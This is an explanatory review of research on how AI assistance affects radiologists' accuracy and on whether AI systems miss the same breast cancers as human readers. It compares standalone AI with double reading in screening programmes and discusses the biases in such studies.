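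Yu and colleagues did this one case at a time, judging a radiologist's skill from all their other cases. Each additional point of unassisted error was associated with only 0.077 points of additional gain, which was not significantly different from zero (95% confidence interval −0.097 to 0.251). When they deliberately used the same cases for both measurements, the figure rose to 0.357 and became highly significant. Most of the extra gain that weaker readers appeared to get was therefore an artefact of using the same cases twice. The one exception among the individual findings was judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, where weaker readers gained somewhat more even after a correction for testing fifteen findings.

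Martin used a similar method on all 227 radiologists but scored each judgement as either right or wrong. Less accurate radiologists gained slightly more, though the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.052). Martin then accounted for calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points. Radiologists with smaller gaps gained more from AI than others who were equally accurate, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others with the same gap. Accurate radiologists tend to have smaller gaps, so these two associations partly cancel out when accuracy is considered alone.

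This explanation is plausible because people who know how reliable they are should be better at deciding when to take advice, but the evidence for it is fragile. Neither association was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists intended to match the sample Yu and colleagues used, and the link with calibration was also not significant with a more detailed measure of calibration. Martin did not preregister the analysis.

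### Trainees and consultants

Regression to the mean cannot explain every result in which weaker readers gain more, because studies that compare trainees with consultants group readers by job title rather than test score. In the Singapore mammography study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, only the trainees improved significantly with AI. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) found that AI brought novices up to the accuracy of more experienced readers on chest X-rays.

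These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, who studied only professional radiologists. AI may help trainees more than consultants even if years of experience make little difference to how much it helps qualified radiologists.

But the wider evidence on trainees is weak. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, but many of the groups had only one reader. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of detecting small lung growths on CT scans, sensitivity rose by 17.4 percentage points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. The senior figure came from one study, and the studies defined "junior" differently, so the review warns against concluding that juniors benefit more. *Deep Learning Algorithms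 Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of layered breast X-rays, found no significant improvement for junior or senior readers.

### When the AI is wrong

The accuracy of the AI's predictions mattered more than any characteristic of the radiologists that Yu and colleagues measured. The table shows the average effect of assistance by how far the AI's probability was above or below the specialists' average.

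| Size of the AI's error | AI's probability too low | AI's probability too high |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 points | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| 20 to 40 points | +2.7 | −2.9 |
| 40 to 60 points | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 60 to 80 points | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| More than 80 points | No cases | −16.8 |

The AI's overestimates did much more harm than underestimates of the same size. Its error exceeded 80 points in only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 in which it was 20 points or less. Readings with these small errors improved by an average of 0.68 points, which added up to enough to offset the few large losses.

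A prediction 50 points too low may have helped because some radiologists had put the probability too high, and the AI's low number pulled them back towards the specialists' view. But Yu and colleagues caution against inferring a psychological mechanism from these figures, because the AI makes large errors on particular kinds of X-ray, which may also be unusual in other ways. The pattern also varied between findings. For pneumonia and for consolidation, a dense patch in the lung, more accurate predictions went with worse effects.

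A radiologist cannot use this table to decide when to trust the AI, because the size of the AI's error is known only after the specialists have given their opinion. But a hospital can check a system's accuracy on its own patients before anyone there uses it.

### Tailoring AI to the radiologist

Radiologists also respond very differently to AI in everyday work. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, some radiologists rejected half of the lung clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since the quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans had typically read only about seven. Again, experience was not clearly linked to the rejection rate.

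A hospital that monitors how often radiologists reject the AI's findings may not learn who uses AI badly, because a high rejection rate can have different causes. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's alerts before signing a report. Those who did so for about 26% of alerts rejected 9% of the clots the AI flagged. The rejection rate was about 19% both for radiologists who rarely looked at the alerts (8% of them) and for those who looked most often (45%). The researchers suggest that the first group ignored the AI while the second checked it closely. Without an independent diagnosis, the rates do not show which radiologists were right.

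Pranav Rajpurkar, a senior researcher on the 2024 study, concluded that AI assistance should be personalised, according to Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?*. In *Beyond the AJR* (2024), a commentary in the American Journal of Roentgenology, Angela Udongwo and Farouk Dako also called for research on individual approaches. They wrote that combining AI and radiologists sounds prudent but might in practice be a case of "too many cooks in the kitchen", as Health Imaging's *'Too many cooks in the kitchen'* reported.

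Since a radiologist's CV doesn't predict whether AI will help, Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with and without AI on cases that resemble the hospital's own. The test would need to be large because the gain in accuracy varies widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points in Martin's data. With 60 patients, the standard error for one radiologist would be about 1.2 points (9.4 ÷ √60), more than twice the average gain of 0.52. Reducing it to 0.5 points would take about 350 patients, with each X-ray read both with and without AI. A smaller test could still identify a radiologist whose accuracy falls sharply with AI.

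Udongwo and Dako also suggested that AI systems should explain their predictions, because the radiologists in the experiment saw only probabilities. Explanations might help radiologists recognise the AI's errors, but could also make wrong advice more persuasive. In a study of 220 doctors, including 132 radiologists, participants seemed to rely too much on AI when it pointed to a specific area of a chest X-ray, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024).

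Training may be more promising. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment on cancer diagnosis that randomly varied whether participants had AI during training, during the later task, or both.

| AI during training | AI during the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

Participants who had trained with AI did better even after losing access to it. When using AI, they also did better than people who had trained without it. Those who had AI only during the task raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers. In a screening programme, the harm from those missed cancers could outweigh the benefit of higher overall accuracy.

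## Whether AI and radiologists miss the same cancers

A second reader, whether a radiologist or an AI system, helps a screening programme only by finding cancers that the first reader misses. Two equally accurate readers may therefore together find many more cancers than either would alone, or almost no more, depending on their error overlap, which is the extent to which they miss the same cancers.

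### The arithmetic of a second reader

The chance that both readers miss a cancer is:

P(both miss) = P(reader 1 misses) × P(reader 2 misses) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the misses are independent, meaning that each reader is equally likely to miss a cancer whether the other found it or missed it. It is positive if the readers tend to miss the same cancers, and negative if each tends to find what the other misses.

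Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each miss 15% of cancers. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same 2.25% of cancers (0.15 × 0.15). But if the radiologist misses 60% of the cancers that the AI misses, that overlap rises to 9% (0.15 × 0.60). The difference, 6.75 percentage points, is the covariance of their misses. This radiologist alone finds 850 of every 1,000 cancers, and the table shows how many more the AI would add.

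| Overlap | Cancers both miss, per 1,000 | Cancers the AI adds, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 22.5 | 127.5 |
| Radiologist misses 60% of what the AI misses | 90 | 60 |
| Both miss exactly the same cancers | 150 | 0 |

Independence is unrealistic because some cancers are harder to see than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cancers do not show on the mammogram, and each reader also misses 50 of the other 900, independently. Each reader misses 15% overall, but both miss about 103 of the same cancers, the 100 invisible ones and about three others. Many of the cancers that both miss may be ones that nobody could have found on that image, so a large overlap does not prove that AI and radiologists share a weakness.

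### A million Norwegian examinations

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran Vara's system on 1,017,208 examinations from 2004 to 2021 at ten Norwegian centres. Two radiologists had read each examination without AI. Screening had detected 5,977 cancers, and another 1,812 appeared later as interval cancers. The system produces one score for clearing examinations and another for flagging them. The table uses the clearing score for the bottom 70% and the flagging score for the top 3%.

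| AI score | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 70% of examinations | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) |
| In between | 999 (16.7%) | 843 (46.5%) |
| Highest 3% of examinations | 4,871 (81.5%) | 344 (19.0%) |

The radiologists found the 107 cancers in the top row, but the AI rated them among the least suspicious examinations. If nobody had read the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations, the programme's sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%. Some of the 107 were also difficult for the radiologists. In 40, one radiologist had rated the mammogram negative and the other only "probably benign". But in 12, both radiologists had rated the suspicion at least intermediate, and Hovda and colleagues think the AI should probably have scored these higher.

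Both the radiologists and the AI missed the 625 interval cancers in the same row, which the AI gave low scores. At the high end of the AI's scale, both found the 4,871 screen-detected cancers, so a second reader of either kind would have added nothing.

The 344 interval cancers with high scores are the extra cancers AI might have detected. Both radiologists had rated 226 of them negative. In the other 118, at least one radiologist had noticed something, but the programme either did not recall the woman or recalled her and did not find the cancer.

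The overlap can be calculated from these counts. If the AI had flagged the top 3% of examinations, close to the programme's actual recall rate of 3.2%, it would have missed 33.0% of all the cancers. The radiologists missed 23.3%, if every interval cancer counts as a miss. Both would have missed 18.8% of the cancers (1,468 of 7,789), compared with 7.7% if their misses were independent. The AI would have missed 81% of the cancers that the radiologists missed and 18.5% of those they found.

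Part of this overlap probably comes from cancers that were invisible or did not yet exist at the time of screening. Of the interval cancers in the lowest-scoring 70%, 38.9% were grade 3, the most abnormal-looking grade, compared with 25.4% of those in the top 3%. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the cancers missed by both AI and radiologists were fast-growing.

The overlap also depends on the threshold. If the AI had flagged the top 10% of examinations, it would have caught 38.2% of the interval cancers but flagged more than 100,000 examinations.

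### Which cancers each one misses

An AI system and a radiologist can find the same number of cancers but not the same ones. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) compared ScreenPoint Medical's AI system, Transpara, with the first reader in southern Denmark. The researchers set Transpara's threshold so that its sensitivity matched the first reader's, and each found 1,301 of 2,041 cancers. But the AI found 100 more interval cancers than the first reader and 100 fewer of the cancers detected at screening. Each must therefore have found at least 100 cancers that the other missed. Kühl and colleagues found a similar pattern with Lunit's system.

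In a German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added the AI software Transpara to the usual two radiologists, who did not see its results until the consensus conference. The three readers found 115 cancers among 15,356 women. The AI and at least one radiologist both flagged 92, the radiologists alone found 13, and the AI alone found 10. Nine of the 10 cancers that only the AI found were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue, and all nine were of a slow-growing type that usually responds to hormone treatment. The researchers acknowledge that finding more such tumours may lead to some unnecessary treatment.

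Four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors targeted by common breast cancer drugs. The study included only 12 triple-negative cancers. The AI found eight and the average radiologist found about ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The larger Danish study offers some evidence that AI is weaker on aggressive cancers. Of 207 cancers without oestrogen receptors, a group that includes triple-negative cancers, the first reader found 96 and the AI found 75. But this was one of many comparisons, and Elhakim and colleagues saw no clear pattern across tumour types.

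*Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Oberije, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found no such weakness in British data. Grade 3 tumours made up 17.2% of the invasive screen-detected cancers the AI found and 17.3% of those the first reader found. Some of the researchers worked for the company that made the system. Similar proportions are also little evidence that the AI and the reader found the same cancers, since two readers could find the same mix of tumours in entirely different women.

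AI may be better than radiologists at finding lobular cancers, which often spread through the breast without forming a distinct lump. In the German study, it found 13 of 14, while the average radiologist found seven. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, six of the 15 cancers that at least one human first reader missed were lobular, compared with two of the eight that the AI missed. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* found eight lobular tumours among the 66 cancers that only AI detected and one among the 38 that only radiologists detected. The advantage was much smaller in the Danish data, where the AI found 128 of 222 lobular cancers and the first reader found 117, a difference that could be due to chance.

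The cancers that AI misses may also be smaller and harder to see than those that human readers miss. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025), 14 radiologists examined 26 cancers on which Lunit's system and earlier human readers had disagreed. The 15 cancers that the AI had missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the 11 that the human readers had missed. The radiologists reported seeing no lesion in 29.0% of readings of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 15.6% for those that the human readers had missed.

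The researchers suggest that human readers more often overlooked the tumour, whereas the AI more often misjudged it, scoring it below the recall threshold, sometimes only slightly. Oversights are the errors a second reader can most easily correct. But the sample was tiny, and ten of the 11 cancers that human readers missed came from one centre in Padua.

The results on breast density conflict. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour. In van Winkel and colleagues' sample, eight of the 11 cancers that human readers missed were in breasts that the AI measured as dense, compared with five of the 15 that the AI missed. The study of breast cancer survivors found no significant difference in breast density between cancers detected only by AI and those detected only by radiologists.

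### Whether they raise the same false alarms

Overlap in false alarms is helpful, unlike overlap in missed cancers. If a programme recalls every woman whom either reader flags, it will recall fewer healthy women when the two readers raise the same false alarms.

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the AI system Transpara with radiologists on 3,183 screening examinations with tomosynthesis. AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists* reported that each raised false alarms in nearly 10% of examinations. The AI alone raised 233, the radiologists alone 237, and both 71. They would have shared about 30 by chance, so their false alarms overlapped somewhat, but not much. Recalling every woman whom either flagged would have meant 541 false alarms, compared with the radiologists' 308.

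The AI and the radiologists both raised false alarms on 71 examinations, but they had flagged at least one of the same findings in only 46 of them, according to Hall (2025), in *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives*. Harmless calcifications (small deposits of calcium) made up 40% of the findings that only the AI flagged, while masses made up 47% of those that only radiologists flagged. Women with dense breasts accounted for 24% of the false alarms raised only by the AI and 57% of those raised only by radiologists.

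A Norwegian review also found that calcifications often cause AI errors. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) selected examinations scored in the top 5% by both Lunit's system and one developed in Norway. Two radiologists reviewed 120 examinations of women who had remained free of cancer for six years and 120 with screen-detected cancer. Only the AI had raised false alarms on the cancer-free examinations, since the original readers had rated them all negative.

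| Feature | Cancer-free examinations, marked by Lunit's system | Examinations with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Calcifications alone | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| Mass with smooth or indistinct edges | 12.5% | 26.7% |
| Mass with spikes radiating from it | 0% | 29.2% |

The Norwegian system produced nearly the same pattern. Calcifications in the cancer-free examinations were mostly faint and hazy, while those in the cancers more often varied in size and shape.

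Earlier mammograms help explain why radiologists did not raise the same false alarms. When the reviewers had an earlier mammogram for comparison, they rated 56 of 60 cancer-free examinations negative. Without one, they rated 35 of 60 negative and nearly all the rest "probably benign". A calcification that has not changed for years is less worrying, but neither AI system could compare a mammogram with earlier ones. The reviewers knew that none of these women had cancer, which probably made them more lenient in both groups. A system that used earlier mammograms might raise fewer of these false alarms.

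Because so many of the AI's flags are false alarms, radiologists may also dismiss some cancers that only the AI flagged. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women, radiologists discussed every flagged examination before deciding whom to recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reported that they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. The radiologists were more selective with the AI's flags, which would raise the share of recalled women with cancer but may also have led them to dismiss some cancers the AI had correctly detected.

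### Cancers that nobody finds

A study that counts only cancers found at screening leaves out every cancer that both AI and radiologists missed. This can be misleading, as the German study shows. The AI missed 13 of the 105 cancers that the radiologists found, or about 12%, and found ten that they missed. If it had also missed 12% of the cancers that the radiologists missed, both would have missed only one or two cancers.

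The true number was probably much higher. Lehnen and colleagues cite earlier estimates that German screening detects about 70% of cancers. At that rate, the radiologists, who found 105 cancers, would have missed more than 40. The AI found at most ten of those, so all three readers would have missed at least 30 or so, but the study did not follow the women for long enough to count them.

Following women until their next screen reveals many of these cancers, so a randomised trial can compare how many interval cancers occur with and without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reported that the MASAI trial did this with 105,915 women and found AI-supported screening noninferior, meaning that its interval cancer rate was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. This comparison doesn't require anyone to judge whether a cancer was visible on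 the earlier image.

In studies of old mammograms, an AI can give a high score without marking the place where the cancer later appeared. Hovda and colleagues did not check for this, so some of the 344 high-scoring interval cancers may have been flagged by chance. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, did check, in women whose cancers were found at screening and whose two previous mammograms had both received high AI scores. Lunit's system had marked the right place in 26 of 43 cases four years before diagnosis, and in 35 two years before.

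Two radiologists then reviewed the same images, knowing where each cancer had later appeared. In 23 of the 26 correctly marked images from four years before diagnosis, they still saw nothing or only signs too vague to justify a recall. The AI may therefore detect some cancers before radiologists can recognise them, but a radiologist who had to approve each recall would probably reject many of these early warnings.

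### Learning from radiologists' mistakes

AI may also miss the same cancers as radiologists because it learns from their work. Developers train a system on images, each labelled as showing disease or not. If the labels come from radiologists' opinions, an image with a cancer they overlooked is labelled healthy. CheXpert, the chest X-ray model in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, was trained on labels that software extracted from radiologists' written reports.

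AI trained on radiologists' labels can be more consistent than the radiologists and still repeat their systematic errors. Occasional oversights in the labels do little harm. Suppose 100 training images contain a faint pattern that always indicates cancer, and radiologists recognised it in 70. The system learns that the pattern means cancer 70% of the time, so it will probably flag the pattern whenever it appears, including in cases a radiologist would have missed. But if radiologists recognised the cancer in only two of the 100 images, the system learns that the pattern is almost always harmless and will miss the cancer too.

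Biopsy results make better labels, but women usually have a biopsy only after a radiologist notices something suspicious. ScreenPoint trained the version of Transpara used in Germany on more than 200,000 mammograms. These included over 10,000 with cancers that a biopsy had confirmed or earlier readers had missed, according to Lehnen and colleagues. A system can learn from missed cancers to find what radiologists overlook, but only if someone eventually diagnosed the cancer and linked it to the earlier image.

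The Norwegian overlap could reflect inherited errors, cancers that were invisible on the mammogram, or both. Telling these explanations apart would require an independent test, such as magnetic resonance imaging, for women whom neither AI nor radiologists had flagged. Elhakim and colleagues consider it unnecessary and unethical to test every woman so extensively.

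## AI as the only reader compared with two radiologists

If an AI system replaced both radiologists, nobody would catch the cancers it missed. To find as many cancers as before without more false alarms, it would have to match the whole double-reading procedure, including the discussion or third reading that settles disagreements. Researchers have mostly tested this by running AI on stored mammograms and comparing its output with radiologists' decisions, made either in the clinic at the time or in a later experiment. AI has often beaten individual radiologists in the experiments, but in whole screening populations it has usually done worse than two radiologists working together.

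### The first comparisons

In 2019, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues ran an early version of ScreenPoint's Transpara on nine sets of mammograms that 101 radiologists had read for other experiments. It outperformed 61% of the radiologists. Schiaffino and colleagues note that it did so without access to the women's earlier mammograms. In a Dutch set of 199 examinations, 39.7% of which showed cancer, the researchers set Transpara's threshold to match the average specificity of nine radiologists (79%). Its sensitivity was 80%, compared with their 77%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −6.2 to 12.6 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

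Lotter and colleagues reported a much larger lead for AI in 2021. They compared a system from the American company DeepHealth with five radiologists on the mammograms of 285 women, 46% of whom had cancer. At the radiologists' average specificity, the AI found 96.2% of the cancers and the radiologists found 82.0%.

McKinney and colleagues (2020) compared Google's system with the decisions radiologists had originally made in the clinic. Their American sample included 3,097 women, 22.2% of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 27 months. The system had a sensitivity of 56.2% and a specificity of 84.3%, compared with 48.1% and 80.8% for the single radiologist who had read each mammogram. The researchers had used separate data to choose a threshold that would put the AI ahead on both measures.

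The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the British government on screening, commissioned a review of such studies, *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021). It included twelve studies, covering 131,822 women. In five small laboratory experiments, AI either outperformed the average radiologist or made radiologists who used it more accurate. But in the three studies that compared AI with radiologists' original decisions, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. Two of these studies also compared AI with the joint decision of two radiologists, which was more accurate than every system they tested.

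The figure of 34 out of 36 is weak evidence about commercial products, because 31 of the systems were entries in a single competition, the DREAM challenge. Schaffter and colleagues (2020) tested the entries on the mammograms of 68,008 consecutive Swedish women. When they set the best entry to find as many cancers as two radiologists (83.9%), it wrongly flagged 18.8% of healthy women, compared with 1.5% for the radiologists. A combination of the eight best entries did better, but was still less specific than the first reader alone (92.5% against 96.7%), even though the researchers had picked the eight using the same mammograms.

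Salim and colleagues (2020) tested three unnamed commercial systems on 8,805 women from an overlapping Swedish population. At the first reader's specificity, the best system found 81.9% of cancers, compared with 77.4% for the first reader and about 67% for the other two systems. Two radiologists with a consensus discussion found 85.0%, but the difference from the best system could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The two radiologists raised about 15 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, compared with 34 for the AI.

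Freeman and colleagues also think that the radiologists in McKinney's American sample were less accurate than is usual in practice, either because the cases were harder or the readers were less expert. The radiologists in *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, a study of Asian women, may also have been less accurate than usual, as they recalled 22.5% of those screened. The AI's sensitivity was similar to theirs (67.1% against 69.9%), but its specificity was far higher (93.0% against 77.6%). The same AI system can therefore look much better than radiologists in one country and no better in another.

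### Whole screening populations

Two Danish studies avoid hand-picked cases by including nearly every woman screened in one region between 2014 and 2018. Kühl and colleagues tested Lunit's system, and Elhakim and colleagues tested Transpara. The table compares these results with the earlier ones. Each pair of figures gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent.

| Study | Sample (share with cancer) | How researchers set the AI's threshold | Follow-up for cancers | AI alone | One radiologist | Two radiologists, with consensus or arbitration |
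|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Ruiz, Dutch set | 199 examinations (39.7%) | To match readers' average specificity | Next screen, about 2 years | 80 / 79 | 77 / 79 | Not compared |
| Lotter | 285 women (46.0%) | To match readers' average specificity | 3 months | 96.2 / 66.9 | 82.0 / 66.9 | Not compared |
| McKinney, American data | 3,097 women (22.2%) | On separate data | 27 months | 56.2 / 84.3 | 48.1 / 80.8 | Not compared |
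| Salim, best of three systems | 8,805 women (8.4%) | To match first reader's specificity | 12 months | 81.9 / 96.6 | 77.4 / 96.6 | 85.0 / 98.5 |
| Schaffter, best entry | 68,008 women (1.1%) | To match two readers' sensitivity | 12 months | 83.9 / 81.2 | 77.1 / 96.7 | 83.9 / 98.5 |
| Kühl and colleagues | 249,402 examinations (0.8%) | To match first reader's specificity | 24 months | 62.6 / 97.7 | 63.5 / 97.7 | 74.0 / 97.8 |
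| Elhakim and colleagues | 257,671 examinations (0.8%) | To match first reader's specificity | 24 months | 58.6 / 97.8 | 63.7 / 97.8 | 73.9 / 97.9 |

Sensitivities in different rows are not comparable, because the follow-up periods differ.

Lunit's system did about as well as the Danish first reader on every measure. Transpara did worse on almost the same mammograms. To find as many cancers as the first reader, it would have had to recall 3,369 more women, an increase of 48%. Whether AI "matches a radiologist" therefore depends on the product and its version.

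Neither system performed nearly as well as double reading. In the study by Kühl and colleagues, about 82 of every 10,000 examinations involved cancer. Two radiologists with an arbitrator found about 60 of these cancers and Lunit's system found about 51, with similar numbers of false alarms.

Other large studies also found that AI alone performed worse than radiologists. In the Norwegian study of a million examinations described earlier, Vara's system alone would have found fewer cancers than the two radiologists at a similar recall rate. A German study of more than a million mammograms found AI alone less accurate than a single radiologist, but Kühl and colleagues point out that it excluded over 35% of participants.

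AI can find more cancers than two radiologists if the programme accepts many more recalls. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested an AI system on a sample with a higher share of cancers than normal screening. The system gave its top score to 92.7% of the 949 cancers found at screening and 40.0% of the 305 interval cancers. Flagging every examination with that score would have caught about 80% of all the cancers, compared with 76% for double reading. But 9.1% of the women with negative screening results also had the top score, about three times the share that Norwegian programmes normally recall for any reason.

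*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* tested another system on 275,900 examinations. Its specificity ranged from 89.2% to 96.1% across sites and makes of mammography machine, but only from 89.2% to 89.9% within a British region that used three makes, so specificity varied more by location than by make. Freeman and colleagues, who saw the results before publication, noted that the AI was more sensitive but less specific than the first reader, and less accurate than two readers with consensus.

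*Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025), a more recent review of 31 studies with more than two million examinations, concluded that standalone AI had AUCs comparable to those of radiologists and found similar numbers of cancers in ordinary screening populations. This fits the Danish results if "radiologists" means individual readers. Even with a comparable AUC, AI can also perform worse than radiologists at the strict thresholds used in screening. The review called for long-term population studies before AI is considered as a standalone reader.

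### Why test sets flatter AI

In a review of sixteen studies described by Schiaffino and colleagues, AI had a higher pooled AUC than radiologists (0.87 versus 0.81) when the radiologists read ordinary mammograms for an experiment. The two performed similarly when the comparison used the decisions radiologists had originally made on consecutive women.

One likely reason is that radiologists read differently in a laboratory. They know that no patient depends on the answer, and they may expect to see many cancers. In Lotter's experiment, they wrongly flagged about a third of the healthy women (average specificity 66.9%), whereas the Danish first readers wrongly flagged about 2%. Such experiments compare AI with radiologists at a false-positive rate that no European programme would accept, and AI's lead may not hold at a lower rate.

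The way researchers choose cases can distort sensitivity and specificity. A high proportion of cancers does not by itself distort them, because sensitivity is calculated only from the women with cancer and specificity only from the women without. If researchers include every cancer from a clinic and a random sample of healthy women, as McKinney's team did, the effect is probably small. But the researchers who assembled the Dutch set chose some examinations for how difficult they seemed. Images that people find difficult will lower the radiologists' scores, while some of them may be easy for the AI.

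Averaging the readers' results can also make them look worse than they are. Suppose two radiologists are equally good at telling cancers from healthy breasts, but one recalls more readily than the other. The first has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and the second has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Their average is 80% on both measures. The standard statistical model of ROC curves assumes that readers' suspicion follows one bell curve for cancers and another for healthy breasts. Under that model, an equally able reader with a specificity of 80% would have a sensitivity of about 83%. An AI system no better than either radiologist would therefore appear to beat their average by three points, the same as the AI's lead in the Dutch set.

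Access to earlier mammograms also affects the comparison. In the Norwegian review described above, radiologists were much more willing to dismiss harmless findings when they had these images. Experiments that leave them out remove an advantage radiologists normally have. In the study by Kühl and colleagues, the Danish radiologists had earlier images, which Lunit's system did not use.

The largest difference is that most test sets contain no second reader and no arbitration. The Danish first reader found 63.5% of cancers and the second found 67.8%, but the complete procedure found 74.0%. The two readers disagreed about roughly 3% of examinations. Among these, the arbitrator recalled 91.2% of the women with cancer and cleared 52.5% of those without. Double reading adds the cancers that only one reader noticed, and arbitration then removes about half of the false alarms that came with them.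 An AI system with a single threshold cannot do this, because lowering the threshold to find more cancers always adds false alarms.

The first reader is usually the junior member of the pair. In the study by Kühl and colleagues, radiologists with less than five years of screening experience did 56.5% of the first readings, while those with at least ten years did 68.0% of the second readings and 90.9% of the arbitrations. So an AI system that matches the first reader has usually matched the least experienced of the radiologists it would replace.

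### Biases that favour the radiologists

Verification bias, described earlier, works in the opposite direction, since only the women whom radiologists recalled had further tests. In the table's invented example, AI and the radiologists each find tumours in 70 of the 100 women who have them. Further tests confirm all the tumours that the radiologists found, but only half of the rest are diagnosed before follow-up ends.

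| Who flagged the tumour | Tumours present | Tumours the study counts |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 |
| Radiologists only | 20 | 20 |
| AI only | 20 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 70% | 82% (70 ÷ 85) |
| AI's sensitivity | 70% | 71% (60 ÷ 85) |

The study overestimates the performance of both the AI and the radiologists, but it overestimates the radiologists' far more, so it shows an 11-point difference where none exists. A shorter follow-up increases this bias, so the 12-month limit in the two Swedish studies probably put the AI at a disadvantage. Counting only cancers found at screening would favour the radiologists most.

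This bias could be large, judging by the Danish data. Kühl and colleagues repeated their analysis to include cancers found at the next screening round or up to seven years later. The AI's sensitivity was then 35.1%, compared with 31.5% for the first reader. The share of women flagged by the AI who had cancer rose from 18.4% with the two-year follow-up to 22.6% with the longer one. That increase represents about 290 women whom the original analysis had counted as false alarms. The AI had found about 230 fewer cancers than double reading, so if further tests at the time could have found most of these 290 tumours, much or all of the gap would disappear.

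But some of those tumours had probably not yet formed, or were too small for any test to find. The AI may have reacted to features of the breast that make cancer more likely later, rather than to a tumour. The longer follow-up would also increase the number of cancers credited to double reading, but Kühl and colleagues made this comparison only with the first reader. The true gap between AI and double reading is therefore probably smaller than the published one, but these data cannot show by how much.

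### Biases that favour the AI

Studies can also overstate how many cancers the AI detects, because most do not check whether it marked the right place. Elhakim and colleagues cite an earlier study of Transpara that looked at interval cancers with at least faint signs on the original mammogram. Of the cancers the AI marked, only 58% were marked in the right place.

To deal with this, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, ran a commercial AI system on 1,200 mammograms and compared its results with those of 1,258 trained readers. The mammograms came from the test sets that British screening readers use to check their own performance. For breasts with cancer, they scored both the AI and the readers on whether they flagged the correct breast and whether they marked the tumour itself. Because the mammograms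 came from test sets, the problems with laboratory studies remain.

The choice of threshold can also favour the AI. In both Danish studies, the researchers set the threshold after seeing how the radiologists had performed on the same mammograms. With samples this large, the match is unlikely to be luck. But a clinic must choose a threshold before it knows the results, and one chosen on older images can fail on new ones, as happened with Google's system in London. Only one of the twelve studies in Freeman's review used a threshold fixed in advance.

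Researchers can also choose which system to emphasise. The best system in Salim's study was better than the first reader, but the other two were worse. A hospital replacing its first reader could not have told which system to buy, because it would not have known the products' names.

Finally, studies leave out examinations that the software cannot process. Kühl and colleagues excluded 8.3% of examinations, including about 5% for technical reasons. For example, their version of Lunit's software could not process examinations with more than four images. The developers told them that this was mainly a problem with old data and might not occur in a clinic. If it did, a programme that relied on AI alone would still need radiologists for thousands of women.

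### What stored mammograms can settle

The evidence is strong enough to justify testing AI in place of one of the two readers. Elhakim and colleagues simulated this with Transpara as the first reader. At the stricter threshold, Transpara and a radiologist found 74.6% of cancers, compared with 73.9% for two radiologists, with the same specificity, but 38% more cases went to arbitration. Transpara was worse than the first reader on its own, but replacing that reader with it made no detectable difference to the programme's accuracy because a radiologist and an arbitrator still corrected many of its errors.

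Part of this result is an assumption, however. When the AI and the second reader disagreed about a woman whose case had never gone to arbitration, there was no real decision to use, so the researchers simulated one from the real arbitrators' average accuracy. An arbitrator who knows that one opinion came from AI might behave differently. Freeman and colleagues excluded such simulations from their review for that reason, and noted that the simulations often supplied the original papers' headline figures.

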